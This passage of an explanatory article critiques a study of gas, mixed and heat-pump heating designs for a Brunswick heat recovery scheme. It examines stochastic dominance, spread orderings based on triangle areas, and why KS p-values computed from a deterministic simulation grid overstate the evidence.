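| Mix and heat pump | Mix, 0.33 | Curves cross | Heat pump, 0.23 |

A distance of 1 means the two sets of runs don't overlap. Under Market, every gas run costs less than every run of the other two designs, because the heat pump is expensive to install and nobody pays for emissions. Under Green, the carbon charge makes gas the most expensive design. Under Neutral, gas is again the cheapest, but the distances are much smaller, and people who prefer lower costs could disagree about which of the two heat-pump designs is better.

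In every scenario, the heat pump emits least, the mix comes next and gas emits most. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 1 for every pair. This ranking depends on the model's assumption that electricity causes lower emissions than gas.

In the Neutral and Green scenarios, the cost already includes the charge on emissions, so a planner who weighs cost against emissions counts part of the emissions twice.

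Volodina and colleagues also compare the scenarios for each design. The gas design costs least under Market and most under Green. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between its cost distributions is 1 for Market and Neutral, and 0.78 for Neutral and Green. The heat pump costs most under Market and least under Green, and its distances are at most 0.33. The gas design's cost therefore depends more on which scenario occurs, at least when the differences are measured in probability. A planner who expects strict climate policy might choose the mix or the heat pump to reduce that risk.

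### Comparing the spread

The published article's main claim is that the heat pump is the most robust design in all three scenarios. Robustness here refers to the spread of the outcomes, which the study compares with a separate ordering.

For a single outcome, we can measure an option's spread by the difference between two independent draws from it. Half the average squared difference equals the variance. A spread ordering compares the whole distribution of these differences. Two draws from option A, which pays 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, differ by 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 with probabilities 0.20, 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Two draws from option C, which pays 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, differ by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with the same probabilities. A's differences first-order dominate C's, so A is more spread out.

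Each Brunswick run has two outcomes, so Volodina and colleagues measure spread with triangle areas. They plot each run as a point, with cost on one axis and emissions on the other, and calculate the areas of the triangles formed by three runs. One design is less spread out than another if its areas are smaller in the sense of first-order dominance.

Switching from euros to millions of euros multiplies every area by the same factor, so the units don't affect the ranking. In the 2020 preprint, the researchers also considered an ordering based on distances between pairs of points. That ordering does depend on the units, so they had to rescale both outcomes to run from 0 to 1.

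The table gives the KS distances between the distributions of areas for the heat pump and the other two designs.

| Scenario | Heat pump and gas | Heat pump and mix |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Neutral | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Green | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The heat pump has the smaller areas in all six comparisons. The mix has smaller areas than gas under Neutral and Green, but their curves cross under Market.

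In a companion paper, *Majorisation as a theory for uncertainty*, Volodina, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) reached the same result with a different method. They sorted the probabilities of each distribution from largest to smallest and compared the running totals. A distribution whose totals are never smaller than another's is more concentrated and so less uncertain. They also combined the scenarios, first with equal weights, then with most of the weight on Green, and then with 90% on Market. The heat pump was the least uncertain design under all three weightings.

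In the last case, the curves for gas and the mix crossed. The companion paper shows that when curves cross, the ranking can depend on which index an analyst uses. Under Market, gas is less uncertain than the mix by Shannon entropy (6.60 against 6.80) but more uncertain by Tsallis entropy (0.931 against 0.928).

### What "robust" leaves out

A spread ordering ignores the level of the outcomes. Option B pays 1 less than A at every rank, so the two have the same spread, although everyone who prefers more to less would choose A. Similarly, a heating design that always costs twice as much as another could count as more robust. Volodina and colleagues warn in the companion paper that uncertainty is only one aspect of such a decision, and that planners would also consider actual costs and emissions.

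The triangles raise a further problem, because their areas combine the variation in both outcomes. For three independent runs, the average squared area is

1.5 × (variance of cost) × (variance of emissions) × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between cost and emissions. A design can therefore have small triangles because its emissions barely change, even if its cost varies a lot. Suppose one design's cost varies twice as much as another's, its emissions vary a tenth as much, and the correlation is the same. Its typical area is then a fifth as large, so it looks far more robust, although its cost is harder to predict. The heat pump has the lowest emissions, so this may explain part of the result. An investor who cares about predictable costs needs the spread of cost alone.

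The spread also covers only variation within a scenario. Volodina and colleagues describe rising electricity prices as a major risk for this kind of heat recovery, but the price trend differs between scenarios, so triangles drawn within one scenario don't include it.

### Recomputing the p-values

The 2021 revision adds one-sided KS tests of first-order dominance. With 81 runs of each design, the large-sample formula becomes

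p = exp(−81 × D²)

where D is the one-sided distance. If the largest gap between the curves is k runs out of 81, this equals exp(−k²/81). The Bonferroni correction for three pairwise comparisons lowers the 5% threshold to 0.0167. The table recomputes five of the tests, each in the direction where the sample curves contradict the null hypothesis of dominance.

| Comparison | Largest gap | p-value | Rejected at 0.0167? |
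|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under Neutral, gas and mix | 30 of 81 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Cost under Green, mix and heat pump | 19 of 81 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Emissions of the heat pump, Market and Neutral | 18 of 81 | 0.018 | No |
| Cost of the mix, Neutral and Green | 16 of 81 | 0.042 | No |
| Cost of the heat pump, Neutral and Green | 15 of 81 | 0.062 | No |

These agree with the reported p-values, and the exact path count gives nearly the same results. The conclusion changes between 18 and 19 runs, so a single run can determine whether the test rejects dominance.

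In the last three rows, the test does not reject dominance in either direction. The mix, for example, costs more under Green than under Neutral. The p-value for the claim that Neutral is more expensive is 0.042, which is above the threshold, and the p-value for the opposite claim is 1, because the sample curves fit it completely.

One reported p-value is inconsistent with the distances. Under Green, the distance is 0.57 in the direction where the heat pump is cheaper than gas, and zero in the other. The p-value should therefore be close to 0 in the first direction and exactly 1 in the second, but the table shows rejections in both.

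### A grid is not a random sample

A KS p-value accounts for chance in drawing samples, but this study involved no random sampling. The researchers chose three values for each input and ran every combination once, so repeating the runs would give the same 81 results.

Sacks et al. (1989) point out in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* that many computer models give identical output when rerun with the same inputs. OSeMOSYS is such a model. If the researchers had run each combination twice, the curves and the distance D would stay the same, but the formula would use 162 runs instead of 81, which would square the p-value. The heat pump's p-value would fall from 0.062 to 0.004, and the test would reject dominance without any new information.

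Something like this seems to have already happened in the emissions results. The reported distances between scenarios are 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 and 0.56, which correspond to 18, 27, 36 and 45 runs out of 81. All four counts are multiples of nine, as we would expect if only two of the four inputs affected emissions, so that each design had nine distinct values per scenario, each repeated nine times. This is plausible because the discount rate changes how much future costs count but not how much carbon a unit of gas releases. With nine observations instead of 81, the exact p-value for a distance of 0.33 is 0.38, while the study reports less than 0.001.

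The tests of spread have a similar problem. A distance of 0.19 with 81 observations gives a p-value of about 0.05, but the study reports 0, so the test must have treated triangles rather than runs as observations. The 81 runs form 85,320 different triangles, and each run belongs to 3,160 of them, so the areas are far from independent. Only 27 triangles can be formed without reusing a run. With 27 observations, the p-value for the distance of 0.24 between the heat pump and the mix is 0.21. Overlapping triangles add some information, so 27 is too low a count, but a p-value of 0 is still far too low.

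The general objection is well known among simulation modellers. White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that anyone who can choose the number of runs can choose the p-value. They describe a reef ecosystem study with 8,000 simulations for each of three versions of a model. The difference between the versions was highly significant, but the researchers ignored that result and concluded from plots that the difference was small. White and colleagues accept using a KS test to compare two distributions if the analyst reports the distance and ignores the p-value.

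They also object that the null hypothesis is known to be false, because the programmer gave the versions different equations. This objection applies to tests of equality but not to the Brunswick tests, whose null hypothesis is dominance. That hypothesis may be true even when the two designs certainly differ.

*Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples* (Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig, 2018) illustrates the problem with a barber who tries out a second barber for one day, fits a model to that day's service times and runs it 1,000 times. The barber gets a p-value of 0.001 for the claim that the expansion will be profitable, but the evidence still comes from a single day, which may have been unusual. Beyond some point, more runs only show more precisely what the model's assumptions imply. In Brunswick, a finer grid with five values for each input would give 625 runs per design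 and much smaller p-values, but no new information about discount rates or heat pumps.

Volodina and colleagues took this view in their 2020 preprint. They used KS distances only to describe how close two designs were, and wrote that "formal statistical tests are not appropriate", partly because the number of simulation runs is artificial. That reason applies equally to the revised version.

A p-value would have a clear meaning if the program had drawn the inputs at random from probability distributions. The runs would then be a random sample of the outcomes the model implies, and the test would show whether more runs might change the ranking.

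### Shared inputs

The runs for all three designs also use the same 81 combinations of inputs, so they are paired. A higher discount rate, for example, probably lowers the net present cost of every design. Volodina and colleagues think this dependence matters less as the samples grow.

More data doesn't reduce the effect of pairing on the KS test. Suppose 80% of the combinations that put one design in the cheaper half of its runs also put another design in the cheaper half of its runs. If the two cost distributions are equal, the scaled gap at the median has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.5 for independent samples. Both values are the same for 81 random pairs as for 81,000.

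Wang and Tang (2021), in *Testing against uniform stochastic ordering with paired observations*, find the same for a stricter order, which requires one option to remain more likely to exceed any level even after both have exceeded some lower level. The large-sample distribution of their statistic still depends on how the two members of a pair are related, so they estimate this dependence from the data. In simulations with 200 pairs from equal distributions, one version of their 5% test rejected between 5.1% and 5.2% of the time at correlations of −0.8, 0 and 0.8.

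If the designs' costs rise and fall together, the true p-values would be lower than the reported ones. An analyst with randomly drawn pairs could use the permutation test for paired data that Wang, Amsler and Schmidt proposed in 2025. It compares the observed distance with the distances obtained after randomly rearranging the data. *ppks* (Tsagris, 2025) provides software for it. Correcting for pairing would still leave the problem that a grid is not a random sample.

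### Crossing curves and high p-values

Volodina and colleagues did not test pairs whose sample curves crossed, reasoning that dominance clearly fails there. This holds only if the runs completely describe each design, in which case the other pairs' curves are exact too and no pair needs a test. If the runs are a sample, the curves might cross by chance, and the one-sided test is a way to check for that.

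They also left out the KS distances for these pairs, so readers can't tell how serious a crossing is. For the mix and the heat pump under Neutral, the other distances give only an upper limit. Gas is cheaper than both, with KS distances of 0.37 and 0.41, so the mix and the heat pump can be at most about 0.4 apart in either direction. The crossing may be trivial, or each design may have a large advantage over part of the range.

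The study also seems to treat crossings inconsistently. Under Neutral, it describes the mix as clearly less spread out than gas, but the p-value in that direction is 0.98, and it would be exactly 1 if the curves didn't cross. The study therefore accepts an ordering here despite a tiny crossing, but treats other crossings as ruling out a test.

Finally, Volodina and colleagues treat a failure to reject dominance as support for it, although a high p-value can't establish dominance. For the cost of the mix, this would mean accepting both that Green is more expensive than Neutral and that Neutral is more expensive than Green, which is possible only if the two distributions are identical.

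### What the runs support

Without the p-values, the strongest result is the ranking by emissions. Every heat pump run emits less than every mix run, and every mix run emits less than every gas run. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how likely each of the 81 combinations is or, by the weighting theorem, on the probabilities of the scenarios. The cost advantage of gas under Market also doesn't depend on how the combinations are weighted.

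The other cost rankings depend on giving all 81 combinations equal weight, so a discount rate of 8% counts as much as 5%. But the discount rate is partly a choice rather than an unknown fact. A city might use 2% and a private investor 8%, and each would want only the 27 runs at its own rate.

Because the designs share their inputs, a planner can also compare them one combination at a time. The distances imply only that gas is cheaper than the mix in at least 30 of the 81 combinations under Neutral, and that the heat pump is cheaper than gas in at least 46 under Green. The actual counts may be much higher. If one design were cheaper in all 81, the ranking would hold for any weights.

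The distances also limit what any weighting of the scenarios can achieve. At some cost under Market, gas is ahead of the heat pump by the full distance of 1. Under Neutral, gas is never behind, and under Green the heat pump is never ahead by more than 0.57. The heat pump can therefore have the better overall cost curve only if

(weight of Market) ≤ 0.57 × (weight of Green)

Equal weights fail this condition. For gas to have the better overall curve, it must make up for the heat pump's lead of 0.57 under Green, which requires

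0.57 × (weight of Green) ≤ (weight of Market) + 0.41 × (weight of Neutral)

With 70% on Green and 15% on each of the others, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 0.21, so gas can't first-order dominate the other design. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because each compares the curves at only one cost.

Under Green, the heat pump is better on both cost and emissions. Under Market and Neutral, gas costs less but emits more, so a planner has to decide how much a tonne of avoided emissions is worth, which can't be determined from dominance on each outcome separately.

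Volodina and colleagues studied only one simplified system, so they call low spread an attractive feature of low-temperature heat recovery if it proves true in general. They suggest higher orders of dominance as a next step for pairs of designs whose curves cross. Their data and code are public, so a planner could already do this for the mix and the heat pump under Neutral by comparing the two designs' expected overspend at every possible budget.
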